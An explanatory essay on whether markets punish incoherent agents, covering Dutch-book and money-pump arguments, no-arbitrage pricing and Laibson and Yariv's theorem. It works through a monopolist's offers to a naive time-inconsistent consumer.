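# Do markets punish irrational agents? Dutch books, the Laibson–Yariv theorem and how much irrationality competition permits

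## The idea that markets punish incoherence

A Dutch book is a set or sequence of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that together leave the agent worse off for certain. Philosophers and statisticians use such trades to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 used the word "coherent" for beliefs that can't be exploited in this way. The word "book" comes from racing, where making a book means only setting the odds and doesn't guarantee the bookmaker a profit, as Wakker points out in *History of the Term Dutch Book*. He guesses that "Dutch" may add the sense of a guaranteed profit.

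Economists and others have further concluded that incoherent agents in markets should lose their wealth or become coherent, so economic models can leave them out. They reason that an agent open to a Dutch book offers free money to an exploiter, the party that proposes the losing trades and gains from them, and that many people in markets are looking for free money. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how markets work, which the Dutch-book argument doesn't describe.

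### Coherent beliefs and coherent preferences

Coherence means different things for beliefs and for preferences. Beliefs are coherent if they obey the probability axioms: no probability is below 0, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. It will either rain tomorrow or not, so the probabilities of rain and of no rain must add to 1.

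Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident of rain and also 60 per cent confident of no rain, and will buy or sell any bet at the price she thinks it is worth. She pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry, and both prices look fair to her. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends 1.20 to collect 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. In general, her loss is the sum of the two prices minus 1. If she had valued each ticket at 0.40, an exploiter would have bought both from her for 0.80 and collected 1. The Dutch-book theorem extends this result to every violation of the probability axioms.

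Coherent beliefs can still be inaccurate. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to rain in the Sahara and 0.1 to no rain satisfies the probability axioms, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, but she will lose nearly every time she bets on rain.

Preferences are coherent if one stable utility function can represent them, meaning that outcomes can be assigned numbers so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Cyclic preferences fail this test. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of an academic who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) and could instead take an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs him little pay, but he prefers C to A because the difference in pay is then large. No utility function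 can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The dean can charge him $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He then has contract A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. A Dutch book that exploits inconsistent preferences rather than inconsistent odds is called a money pump.

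### From possible losses to market discipline

In his lecture notes *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, the economist David Laibson (2018) describes in three steps how economists use such cases to rule out some tastes and beliefs. First, suppose that a consumer has preferences that standard theory excludes. Second, she would then make a series of trades that impoverish her. The third step has two versions. In version (a), the trades bankrupt her, so consumers like her play no important role in the economy. In version (b), economists observe that such trades are uncommon, so the preferences that imply them must be uncommon too.

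The second step already goes further than the philosophers' results. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one about what an otherwise rational agent would do in some possible situation, so it does not show how often that situation arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about beliefs, noting that a "sure loss" is a loss only if the bets are placed and settled. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, and she can decline to bet if she does. She could even make a certain gain of 0.20 if someone bought both rain tickets from her at 0.60 each instead of selling them to her.

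Version (a) therefore has to assume that enough exploiters find the incoherent agents, know what those agents will accept, and trade with them often enough to ruin them. One trip around the dean's cycle costs the academic 1.2 per cent of a $5,000 salary, so the dean would need more than 83 trips to take a full year's pay. An academic who went around once a year would keep nearly all his income. He might also foresee the whole sequence of offers, in which case he could take the first swap, which he likes, and refuse the second.

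The premise also concerns competition, which can protect an agent from losing money through her mistakes. This is a difficulty for version (a), and its name for the mechanism, "market discipline", tends to hide it. Laibson's notes give the example of a consumer who believes that eating an apple will save her life and would pay $10,000,000 for one. Her mistake costs her nothing, because apples in a competitive market sell at the same price to everybody. If she believes instead that only apples from one particular farm will save her, and the farmer knows this, he becomes a monopolist and can charge her more because of her error. The same reasoning applies to the rain tickets. If a bookmaker sells the pair for 1.20, a rival can sell it for 1.19 and still make a certain profit, and the undercutting can continue until the pair costs 1.00. The agent still believes that each ticket is worth 0.60,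 but she pays 1.00 for both, collects 1.00 and loses nothing.

Economists call the end point of such a process a competitive equilibrium. All markets clear at the equilibrium prices, and every agent takes those prices as given and does what she believes is best for herself. Her beliefs need not be correct. A monopolist, by contrast, sets the price, and in the cases that matter here he can make each customer a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An exploiter needs some of this power to profit. If that is right, version (a) works worst in the markets economists usually have in mind when they speak of market discipline.

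Some defenders of rational markets have been wary of version (a) for other reasons. In *Rational Markets*, the finance scholar Mark Rubinstein (2001) defended market rationality against Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural finance, but still called it dangerous ground to reason that only the most rational investors survive. An overconfident investor may hold riskier securities with higher expected returns and grow richer than his sensible neighbour, or he may do something foolhardy and drop out. Rubinstein concluded that such Darwinian speculation was capricious, which seems right as long as nobody has modelled who gains wealth from whom.

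Version (b) instead requires that incoherent agents, if they were common, would produce observable Dutch books. Suppose an economist thinks such agents are equally likely to be common or rare. If there is a 90 per cent chance that common incoherence would produce visible Dutch books, then finding none should lower his confidence that it is common from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the market would have prevented the Dutch books anyway, finding none should leave his confidence at 50 per cent. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets prevent Dutch books for a broad class of preferences, and they accept that the absence of Dutch books therefore does not by itself distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones.

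The two versions are also in some tension. In (a) the damaging trades happen and have their effect, whereas in (b) they hardly happen at all. Both could be true if the trades had ruined every incoherent agent long ago and no new ones entered the market, but new people start trading every day.

### Preferences that change with the date

The professor with three contracts is a philosopher's example. Laibson's notes apply the argument to time-inconsistent preferences, a departure from standard theory that economists take more seriously. DellaVigna's survey of psychology and economics describes the standard theory as assuming, among other things, that people's preferences are consistent over time. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences later wants to depart from the plan she originally liked best, although she has learned nothing new.

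The usual model of this is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the consumer marks down every future period by an extra factor relative to the present. Laibson uses three days and a factor of one half:

- On day 1 she maximises ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on each day.
- On day 2 she maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

Give her eight units of food that keep indefinitely. With logarithmic utility she divides them in proportion to the weights, so on day 1 she eats four and plans to eat two on each of the following days. On day 2 she has four units left, but today now counts twice as much as tomorrow. She eats 2.67 and leaves 1.33. Her preferences are in good order on either day taken alone. The trouble is that no single utility function represents both days' preferences over what is left. (These preferences are also time-separable, meaning that utility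 is a sum of terms, one for each period's consumption. Laibson and Yariv's proof relies on that property.)

A naive consumer does not foresee this and believes on day 1 that she will keep to the plan of two and two. A sophisticated consumer correctly predicts that she will not, and may therefore want to lock some of the food away. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson shows how such preferences give consumers a motive to constrain their own future choices. Economists also use "naive" for a second error, a wrong belief about what a contract will cost, as when someone buys a cheap printer without looking up the price of the cartridges. A model may assume either error, and the results can differ.

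Selden and Wei note in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* that a consumer whose tastes change over time is generally vulnerable to a Dutch book. In Laibson's example, though, she is vulnerable only if she is also naive. A lone arbitrageur who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer per day can leave the naive consumer with less than she began with. He gets nothing from a sophisticated consumer with the same tastes, because she knows she will accept his second offer and takes that into account when judging the first. Proving that someone's preferences are incoherent therefore does not prove that even a monopolist could pump her, since that also depends on what she believes about herself.

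### What "rational markets" can mean

People who say that markets are rational may mean that prices are consistent with one another, that traders are consistent, or that inconsistent traders come to harm. Arguments about market discipline often shift from one claim to another, which is easy to do because the first two rest on the same mathematics.

Arbitrage is riskless profit from inconsistent prices. If bookmakers pay 0.60 for a rain ticket and 0.60 for a no-rain ticket, anyone can sell them the pair for 1.20, pay out 1 and keep the difference. A Dutch book against an agent works the same way, with her opinions in place of posted prices. Nau, a decision theorist, observes that the principle of avoiding a sure loss is called coherence in de Finetti's work and the "Dutch book argument" or "no-arbitrage principle" elsewhere. Nau and McCardle (1991) propose it as a common foundation for decision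 theory, game theory and the theory of markets.

The claims share a principle, but they are not equivalent. Once rival bookmakers have driven the price of the pair of tickets down to 1.00, prices are consistent and the agent suffers no sure loss, even though her beliefs still add up to 1.20. Prices can also be inconsistent when every trader is coherent. For example, people in two towns might hold different but coherent opinions about the weather, so that a rain ticket sells for 0.60 in one town and a no-rain ticket sells for 0.60 in the other. If nobody can trade in both towns, the discrepancy will last.

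Rubinstein's classification of financial markets separates the cases in a similar way. He calls a market "maximally rational" if all investors are rational, which he thinks no financial economist seriously believes. It is "rational" if prices are set as if all investors were rational, and "minimally rational" if prices are not set that way but still leave no abnormal profits for rational investors. He argues, with qualifications, that developed financial markets are "rational", but grants that investors in such markets may trade too much or diversify too little for their own good. Even strong evidence of well-behaved prices therefore cannot establish that traders are coherent or that incoherence is harmless to them.

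A Dutch book is a certain loss, and a market that rules it out may still permit losses on average, or bargains that the consumer regrets. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Ariel Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) use a wider notion, counting an agent as vulnerable to exploitation if a profit-seeking trader can offer her a harmful transaction that she will accept. They show that such exploitation can occur in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value.

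Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. Logic can establish what incoherence makes possible, and for whom, but not that anyone will take the opportunity. Equilibrium theory can show whether sure losses persist once exploiters compete, provided that consumers resemble those in the model. Models of search and contracts drop the assumption that buyers know every price and term, and can show how many careless buyers can remain in a market and who pays for their mistakes. Version (a) is a claim about wealth over time, so it needs models that follow the losers long enough to see whether they disappear. In a laboratory experiment the researcher knows what the goods are worth and can observe prices and individual losses together, but the stakes are usually small and the sessions short. Data from real markets have the scale and duration that experiments lack, but the researcher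 has to infer people's preferences and beliefs from what they buy. The same evidence bears on the broader question of whether one can assume that highly capable agents are coherent. Anyone who assumes this on the ground that exploitation would have corrected them has to show that somebody could have exploited them.

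## What the Dutch-book argument proves

The Dutch-book argument is based on an undisputed theorem about the prices of bets. Philosophers disagree about what the theorem implies for a person's beliefs. Economists who use it to explain why markets should contain few incoherent agents also need it to imply something about those agents' money.

### The theorem and its converse

Suppose a ticket pays a stake S if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If an agent is willing either to buy or to sell the ticket for qS, then q is her betting quotient for that proposition. By the Dutch-book theorem, if a set of betting quotients violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. Ramsey mentioned this result in passing in 1926. De Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting quotients, so he took the theorem to be about beliefs as well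 as prices.

The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, gives the bookmaker a recipe for each axiom. An agent whose quotient is negative will pay him to accept a ticket on which she may later owe him money. If her quotient for a certain truth is 0.9, he buys the ticket from her for 0.90 and collects 1. Additivity takes three tickets. Suppose horses A and B are running in the same race, so at most one of them can win, and the agent's quotients are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for "A or B". The bookmaker buys the A ticket and the B ticket from her for 0.30 each and sells her the "A or B" ticket for 0.70. She has taken in 0.60 and paid out 0.70, and the race cannot win the difference back for her:

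| Result | Balance before the race | "A or B" ticket she holds | Tickets she has sold | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | −0.10 | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| B wins | −0.10 | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Neither wins | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

Her loss is the stake multiplied by the gap between 0.7 and 0.6, so with tickets that pay 1,000 she would lose 100. If her quotient for "A or B" had been 0.5, the bookmaker would have reversed all three trades, and with tickets that pay 1 she would again have lost 0.10.

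John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if an agent's quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees her a loss. This is because each bet has an expected value of zero by her own probabilities. A ticket bought for q, for example, wins her 1 − q with probability q and loses her q with probability 1 − q. Expected values add up, so any finite collection of such bets also has an expected value of zero. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so none exists.

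Without the converse, the argument would have little force, since an agent would have no reason to obey the axioms if a bookmaker could ruin her anyway. But Kemeny and Lehman's converse allows the bookmaker only finitely many bets. With infinitely many, he can make a book against an agent who obeys the basic axioms but violates countable additivity, which extends them to infinite lists of possibilities. De Finetti himself refused to treat countable additivity as a requirement of rationality. The converse also does not cover bets made at different times.

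### Prices without arbitrage

Finance has a theorem with the same mathematics, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. In its finite form there are m possible outcomes and n assets. Asset i costs qᵢ today and pays vᵢⱼ if outcome j occurs. The prices permit no arbitrage if and only if there are positive weights p₁, …, pₘ such that, for every asset,

qᵢ = p₁vᵢ₁ + p₂vᵢ₂ + … + pₘvᵢₘ.

If one of the assets is cash, which costs 1 and pays 1 whatever happens, the weights must add up to 1. They then have all the formal properties of probabilities, and every price is an expected payoff. (With a positive interest rate the weights add up to slightly less than 1, and dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities.)

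One direction of the proof uses the same argument as Kemeny and Lehman's theorem. If the weights exist, the cost of any portfolio is a weighted average of what it pays, so a portfolio that cannot lose and might gain must cost something. The other direction uses Farkas's lemma, a result from linear algebra. By this lemma, either a system of linear equations has a solution without negative numbers, or some combination of the equations shows that it has none. Here that combination is the arbitrageur's portfolio.

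In the horse race, the price of the A ticket requires a weight of 0.3 on A winning, the price of the B ticket requires 0.3 on B winning, and the price of the "A or B" ticket requires these two weights to add up to 0.7. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives 0 = 0.10. This subtraction corresponds to a trade in which an arbitrageur sells the "A or B" ticket, buys the other two and keeps 0.10. If the "A or B" ticket cost 0.60, weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would fit the prices and he would have no arbitrage. The two theorems differ in one detail. In finance, a free ticket that may pay and cannot lose also counts as arbitrage, so every weight must be above zero, whereas avoiding a sure loss requires only that no weight be negative.

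None of this depends on what the traders believe. Suppose everybody thinks the chance of a recession is 10 per cent, but money is worth more to people in a recession than in a boom. They might pay 0.15 for a ticket that pays 1 in a recession and 0.85 for one that pays 1 otherwise. These prices satisfy the probability axioms, even though no trader thinks the chance of a recession is 15 per cent.

### From exploitable to irrational

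The simplest version of the argument has three steps. First, an agent whose degree of belief in a proposition is q will take either side of a $1 bet on it at a price of $q. Second, by the Dutch-book theorem, if her degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, she will accept a set of bets that together lose her money for certain. Third, anyone open to a sure loss is irrational, so her degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms.

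The link between belief and betting is weak when the stakes are very small or very large. Ramsey noted a "reluctance to bother with trifles", and large bets raise other problems. An agent may also value the two sides of a bet differently, because the seller of a ticket gets the money now and pays later, if at all.

Logical truths are a more awkward case. An agent may have to price a ticket on a mathematical conjecture that she knows is either provable or refutable. Being 50 per cent confident may be the best response to her evidence, yet any price between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, since the answer is already fixed. If she must post a price, she may do better to guess 0 or 1, which gives her a chance of posting the right one but misreports a sensible belief.

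An agent can also have incoherent beliefs but quote coherent prices. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, imagine someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails, who divides each by their sum before quoting and so offers 0.50 on both. They reply that if she does this only when a bookmaker is around, she avoids the Dutch book but still has the fault it was meant to diagnose. If she does it whenever she acts, 0.75 was never really her credence. The reply seems right as a point about rationality, but it doesn't help an economist who expects markets to remove her, because adjusting her prices protects her money. Zollman and Dorst describe the bookmaker as "a kind of worst-case scenario, not a prediction about what will really happen".

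Some philosophers have tried to strengthen the argument by assuming that the agent can't refuse bets. She has to post odds, and her opponent then chooses the stakes and which side he takes. If he is also skilled and wants to win as much as possible, incoherent odds will bankrupt her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that prudence then requires coherent odds. A dealer who had to honour her quoted prices in any quantity would be in this position, but most buyers and sellers can refuse a trade.

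An incoherent agent who is exposed to a sure loss can also make a sure gain if the trades are reversed, as with the rain tickets. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. By the same reasoning as the Dutch-book argument, one could argue that everybody ought to violate the axioms. Hájek avoids this conclusion by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent can then also make a sure gain, for instance by buying tickets on rain and on no rain from a stranger for 0.40 each, so the Czech book no longer gives her a reason to become incoherent.

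The Dutch book for additivity also assumes that the agent judges each bet on its own. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets for a chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper, but refuse to make both because he might then have to walk home. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) centres on this assumption. Just as a knife and fork are more useful together than their separate values suggest, an agent may put a low value on a package of bets even though she likes each one. If she can do arithmetic and considers the three horse-race tickets together, she will see the loss of 0.10 and refuse at least one of them. She loses money only if she decides on each ticket separately. Rabinowicz concludes that Dutch-book arguments support conditional advice, which is to obey the axioms if you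 are going to make decisions one at a time. An agent who is offered all the bets at once can easily avoid deciding that way.

Many philosophers respond to such objections by dropping the claim about losses. On their reading, the Dutch book only reveals an inconsistency already present in the agent's valuations. The tickets on A and on B together pay the same as the "A or B" ticket, yet the agent values the pair at 0.60 and the single ticket at 0.70. Ramsey's remarks fit this reading, since he complained that such a person's "choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". It then doesn't matter whether she refuses to bet or meets a Czech bookmaker, because the criticism is of how she values the tickets.

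The charge of inconsistency is easier to defend for additivity than for the other axioms. A person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof, and is less than certain of it, violates the axioms without having two opinions about anything. Even for additivity, the argument has to assume that she values two separate tickets together at the sum of their prices. Given these assumptions about how belief relates to valuation, the Encyclopedia concludes that the argument establishes a defect in how the agent evaluates options, but not that having the defect is always irrational. This is a respectable result for the philosophy of belief but a weaker one for economics, because an inconsistency that exists even without a bookmaker gives no reason to expect anyone to become poorer.

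### Books over time

An agent whose beliefs are coherent each day can still be vulnerable to a Dutch book because of how she revises them from one day to the next. David Lewis devised the standard example, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. It supports the rule of conditionalization, under which an agent who learns only E should set her new probability for A equal to her old probability for A given E.

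Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the barometer will fall overnight, and that if it falls the chance of rain is 80 per cent. She nevertheless plans to be only 60 per cent confident of rain when she sees it fall. In the evening the bookmaker sells her three tickets:

- for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if the barometer falls and it then rains;
- for 0.40, a ticket that pays 0.80 if the barometer does not fall;
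- for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if the barometer falls.

Every price is fair by her current probabilities, and she has spent 0.90 in total. If the barometer does not fall, she collects 0.80 and has lost 0.10. If it falls, she collects 0.20, and the first ticket becomes a simple bet on rain. She now thinks this ticket is worth 0.60 and sells it back to the bookmaker at that price, so she loses 0.10 in this case too.

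The argument requires the bookmaker to know in the evening how the agent will update in the morning. Bas van Fraassen objected that no strategy guarantees a profit from someone who updates differently without having committed herself to a rule. If the agent moved to 0.90 instead of 0.60, the bookmaker would have to pay her 0.90 for the ticket and she would finish 0.20 ahead. The argument also requires that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Dmitri Gallow showed that when they overlap, a bookmaker can make a book against even an agent who conditionalizes.

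Brian Skyrms argues, in an account set out by Rabinowicz, that a person who knows the bookmaker's plan will still buy the evening tickets. He assumes that the bookmaker will return with his morning offer whether or not she bets in the evening, and that he adds a tiny bonus to each trade. If she refuses the evening tickets, she will still sell him a rain ticket for 0.60 if the barometer falls, and in the evening she values that ticket at 0.80. This future sale costs her an expected 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. Buying the evening tickets turns the expected loss of 0.10 into a certain one and earns her three bonuses, so she prefers to buy. She could avoid the loss if she could decide in the evening to make no bets at all, but Skyrms assumes that she cannot bind herself in this way.

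An agent with reasonable beliefs can also be vulnerable to a Dutch book over time. In an example by David Christensen, a man has swallowed a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. He is right not to adopt that belief now, but he thereby violates the principle of Reflection, which requires an agent's present beliefs to defer to the beliefs she expects to hold later. Van Fraassen showed how to make a book against anyone who violates this principle. The man's problem is the drug, and to become more coherent over time he would have to believe already that he can fly.

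An agent who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for conditionalization, can still be exploited if she has the wrong model of how her evidence arises. Catonini and Lanzani's *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* distinguishes sure losses from average losses. Updating by Bayes' rule protects her from every book that makes her lose for certain, even if she is wrong about how likely each piece of evidence is. She is not safe, however, if she still believes possible something that the evidence has ruled out. To avoid every book that makes her lose on average, whatever the truth about the matter she is betting on, she must also have the correct model of how the evidence arises and a ranked series of prior beliefs, in which the next takes over whenever a surprise has ruled out the last.

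One of their applications is a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In a simple case, a game show assigns a contestant one of three doors at random. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other two, always avoiding the prize. The contestant's door still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize, but she wrongly thinks the host opened a door at random, applies Bayes' rule and arrives at one half. She will then pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if the prize is behind her door. She loses about 0.12 on average, wherever the prize is, but gains 0.55 in a third of games. No single contestant faces a sure loss, but a bookmaker who sold such tickets to a thousand of them could expect to make about 117.

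If a Dutch book is defined as a certain loss, this contestant is safe from one and her beliefs are coherent, but the bookmaker still makes money from her. Catonini and Lanzani show that even a bookmaker who is moderately mistaken about the game can construct such bets if the agent's beliefs are far enough from his own. Coherent people also risk losing to a better-informed trader, so that risk is a poor sign of incoherence.

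### Money pumps and foresight

The academic with cyclic preferences over three contracts lost $60 to his dean because he considered every swap as though it were the last. If he knows the dean's plan, he can reason backwards from the end, which decision theorists call backward induction. He would accept the third swap, from the associate professorship back to the full professorship, so accepting the second would leave him a full professor with $60 less. He would rather remain an assistant professor who has paid $20, so he will refuse the second swap. Knowing this, he pays $20 for the first swap, because he likes the assistant professor's salary better than his present contract, and stops there.

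Planning would not have saved him if he failed to predict his own later choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a naive chooser who picks an acceptable final outcome from all those available and sets out towards it without asking whether he will keep to the plan. He might plan to finish as an associate professor, but once he gets there, he prefers to pay another $20 for the full professorship.

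For some years decision theorists commonly held that foresight defeats the money pump. Rabinowicz defended that view himself before presenting, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, a pump that works against a sophisticated chooser. The dean now has three meetings with the academic, and if the academic refuses a swap, the dean offers it again at the next meeting. At the last meeting the academic will accept whatever swap he is offered, because no more offers can follow. At the second meeting, refusing would leave him one step further back in the cycle at the end, and he always prefers the next step even after paying for it. The same is true at the first meeting, where refusing would mean finishing as an associate professor who is $40 poorer, and he would rather be a full professor who is $60 poorer. He therefore accepts all three swaps, knowing exactly where they lead. Rabinowicz proves that this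 works for any number of meetings and a cycle of any length, provided the total payments never become large enough to change the preferences.

The reasoning requires the academic to trust, at every meeting, that he will choose rationally later, even at meetings he could reach only by having already chosen irrationally. But after a foolish choice he may well doubt his future good sense, and doubts of the right kind make it rational to turn down the first offer.

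Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem with what they call the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first offers to let the academic remain a full professor for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship, and if he refuses that, the assistant professorship. Accepting any offer ends the game, and refusing all three lets him remain a full professor for free. At the last step he would take the assistant professorship. At the middle step he would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant professor, and would choose associate. At the outset he is choosing between paying $20 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor, so he pays for a post he could have kept for free. Every choice that backward induction recommends ends the game, so he never has to predict what he would do after a mistake.

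This pump still rests on several assumptions, which Gustafsson states and defends:

- The academic knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, and his preferences do not change along the way.
- If he prefers one contract to another, there is some amount, however small, that he would pay for it.
- What is rational at one stage depends only on what he can still obtain, and not on options that have already gone.
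- Having to pay for the contract when he could have kept it for nothing is no extra harm to him beyond the money.

Without the third assumption, a resolute academic can decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that decision. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice at length. Rabinowicz agrees that rationality does not require it, but he also doubts that exploitable preferences are necessarily irrational, because people can have good reasons for cyclic preferences. For example, each time somebody takes a short cut across a lawn, he saves time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems worthwhile. After several hundred crossings the lawn is ruined, and he would prefer that nobody had ever crossed it.

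Isaac Levi goes further, arguing that at the first meeting the academic cannot choose to refuse all the later offers, because he can only predict how he will respond to them. The academic therefore never rejects an available option that is better in every case, and Levi concludes that the dean has merely taxed him for his preferences. Rabinowicz replies that even if the academic could settle the whole sequence in advance, he would still lose his money if he did not use that ability. The dispute matters a good deal for the theory of rationality but hardly at all for the claim that markets ruin incoherent agents. That claim depends on somebody actually taking the agents' money, and rational people can be impoverished in that way too.

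The size of the tax seems to favour the claim. Gustafsson describes a longer version of the upfront pump in which the victim pays over $1,000,000 at once, rather than $20 at a time, provided his preferences don't change when the same small amount of money is added to every option. But the pump works only if the academic believes that refusing to pay will lead the dean to make all the later offers. In the short version those offers are free swaps, which earn the dean nothing. A dean who cares only about money has no reason to make them once the academic has refused, so he needs some way of committing himself to them.

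### What an exploiter needs

To build any of these books, an exploiter must first find out which bets the agent will accept. In the horse race, he must know that her quotient for "A or B" is above 0.6 to know which tickets to buy and which to sell. If he guesses wrong, he loses the 0.10 to her. Some books also require him to know complicated logical truths that perhaps no bookmaker knows. Catonini and Lanzani think this difficulty is overrated, since a bookmaker can find acceptable bets by trial and error, and an investor in a financial market may even put together a losing set of assets without anyone's help. Trial and error is much more attractive to a firm with a million similar customers than to someone facing one unusual agent who may stop trading at any moment.

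When philosophers use Dutch books to test an agent's rationality, they require that the bookmaker know no more than she does. Otherwise, a bookmaker who knew the result of a race could take money even from a perfectly coherent agent. Zollman and Dorst refine this condition by requiring that he have the same evidence and the same cognitive limits as the agent, so that she does not fail the test just because he can solve very hard computational problems that she cannot. Markets impose no such restriction. Real exploiters may well know more and calculate better than the agent, so incoherence is only one of several ways to lose money to them.

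People's betting behaviour also changes when they suspect this. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, considers two people who have different prior beliefs about an event and who each have private information. Each will bet for or against the event if the odds are good enough, but there is a range of odds at which they will accept neither bet. This range is like the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices, and such a gap can prevent a Dutch book. Suppose the agent in the horse race keeps her incoherent beliefs but demands a margin of 0.05 on every trade. She now sells the A and B tickets for 0.35 each and pays no more than 0.65 for the "A or B" ticket, so the bookmaker would have to spend 0.70 to collect 0.65. Any margin above about 0.033 per ticket protects her, even though her beliefs violate additivity as much as before.

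The same caution applies to oddsmakers, whose odds may not reflect their beliefs. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability*, treat oddsmaking as a game against bettors, in which the oddsmaker chooses his odds strategically. They point out that in equilibrium he need not update his odds as conditional probability prescribes. The Lewis–Teller book is supposed to punish this failure to update, and Border and Segal conclude that it calls into question the use of such arguments as foundations for decision theory. An oddsmaker with impeccable beliefs may have good business reasons for posting odds that look incoherent, and an economist who inferred his beliefs from those odds would get them wrong.

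An exploiter also needs repeated access to the agent. A single three-ticket book takes only 0.10 from her, and the two pumps that work even on an agent with foresight require a dean who can keep coming back or can commit himself in advance to a whole series of offers. In each case the agent must also have nobody else to deal with. In the barometer example, the bookmaker buys back her rain ticket for 0.60 when the barometer has fallen. If a rival who thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent offers her 0.80, she finishes 0.10 ahead instead of 0.10 behind. She still loses 0.10 if the barometer doesn't fall, so she now has an even chance of gaining or losing 0.10 instead of a sure loss. Similarly, a second dean who charged $1 for each swap would reduce the cost of a full cycle from $60 to $3.

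Finally, the Dutch book works only if the agent does not learn from what happens to her. Zollman and Dorst discuss someone who becomes certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but stays at 50 per cent if it lands tails. A bookmaker can buy half a heads ticket from her for 0.25 before the toss, and sell her a whole one afterwards at whatever price she then posts. If the coin landed heads, he receives 1 from her, owes her 1 and collects 0.50 on his half ticket. If it landed tails, he receives 0.50 and owes nothing. After subtracting the 0.25 he paid, he makes 0.25 either way. But she would have posted a price of 1 after heads, so she can infer from her price of 0.50 that the coin landed tails, if she knows that her prices reliably follow her beliefs. Once she infers this, she corrects her belief and the bookmaker can no longer exploit her this way.

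However, an agent can learn from her losses without becoming coherent. Gustafsson remarks that if the academic has to give up his cyclic preferences to keep his money, the money-pump argument has succeeded. That is true if the argument is about those preferences. After losing $60, the academic might rethink how he ranks the three contracts, or he might keep the ranking and stop answering the dean's calls. The payments end either way, so an economist who observed only that they had ended could not tell whether the academic's preferences had changed.

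## Laibson and Yariv's theorem: no Dutch books in competitive markets

If a second dean had undercut the first, the academic would have kept most of his money. Laibson and Yariv prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a consumer with time-inconsistent preferences cannot end up with less than she started with by trading in a competitive market. Laibson's lecture notes illustrate the mechanism with a naive consumer who deals first with a monopolist and then with competing traders.

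She has the logarithmic three-day preferences described earlier. Each day, she gives that day twice as much weight as any later day, but on day 1 she expects to keep weighting days 2 and 3 equally. This time she owns three units of food for day 1, two for day 2 and one for day 3, written (3, 2, 1). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so she ranks plans by c₁ × √(c₂c₃) on day 1 and by c₂ × √c₃ on day 2. Her endowment scores 3√2, or about 4.24, on the day 1 formula.

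### A monopolist's two offers

On day 1 an arbitrageur offers to exchange her endowment for a different bundle, and she has nobody else to trade with. A unit of food is worth the same to him on any day, so he looks for the bundle with the fewest total units that she will accept. She gives day 1 twice the weight of either later day, so that bundle has twice as much food on day 1 as on each of the others, or (2x, x, x). She accepts if it scores at least as high as her endowment, which requires 2x² = 3√2, so x is about 1.456. He offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), a total of 5.83 units, and keeps the remaining 0.174.

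She eats her 2.91 units on day 1, which leaves her 1.46 for each of days 2 and 3. On day 2, today counts twice as much as tomorrow, so the smallest bundle she will accept has the form (2y, y). Her current bundle has a score of 1.456 × √1.456, or 1.758, and 2y × √y equals that when y is about 0.918. The arbitrageur offers her (1.84, 0.92) and keeps another 0.160 units.

She ends up eating (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less than her endowment on every day. Over the two trades she loses 0.3345 of her six units, or 5.6 per cent, although neither trade left her worse off by her own standards when she made it. Each offer leaves her exactly indifferent, so in practice the arbitrageur would add a little food to make sure she accepts. On day 1 she gives up 0.63 units of food for the first two days to get 0.46 more on day 3. On day 2 she gives up 0.54 units of day-3 food to get back 0.38 units of day-2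 food. She would not have made the first trade if she had expected to make the second.

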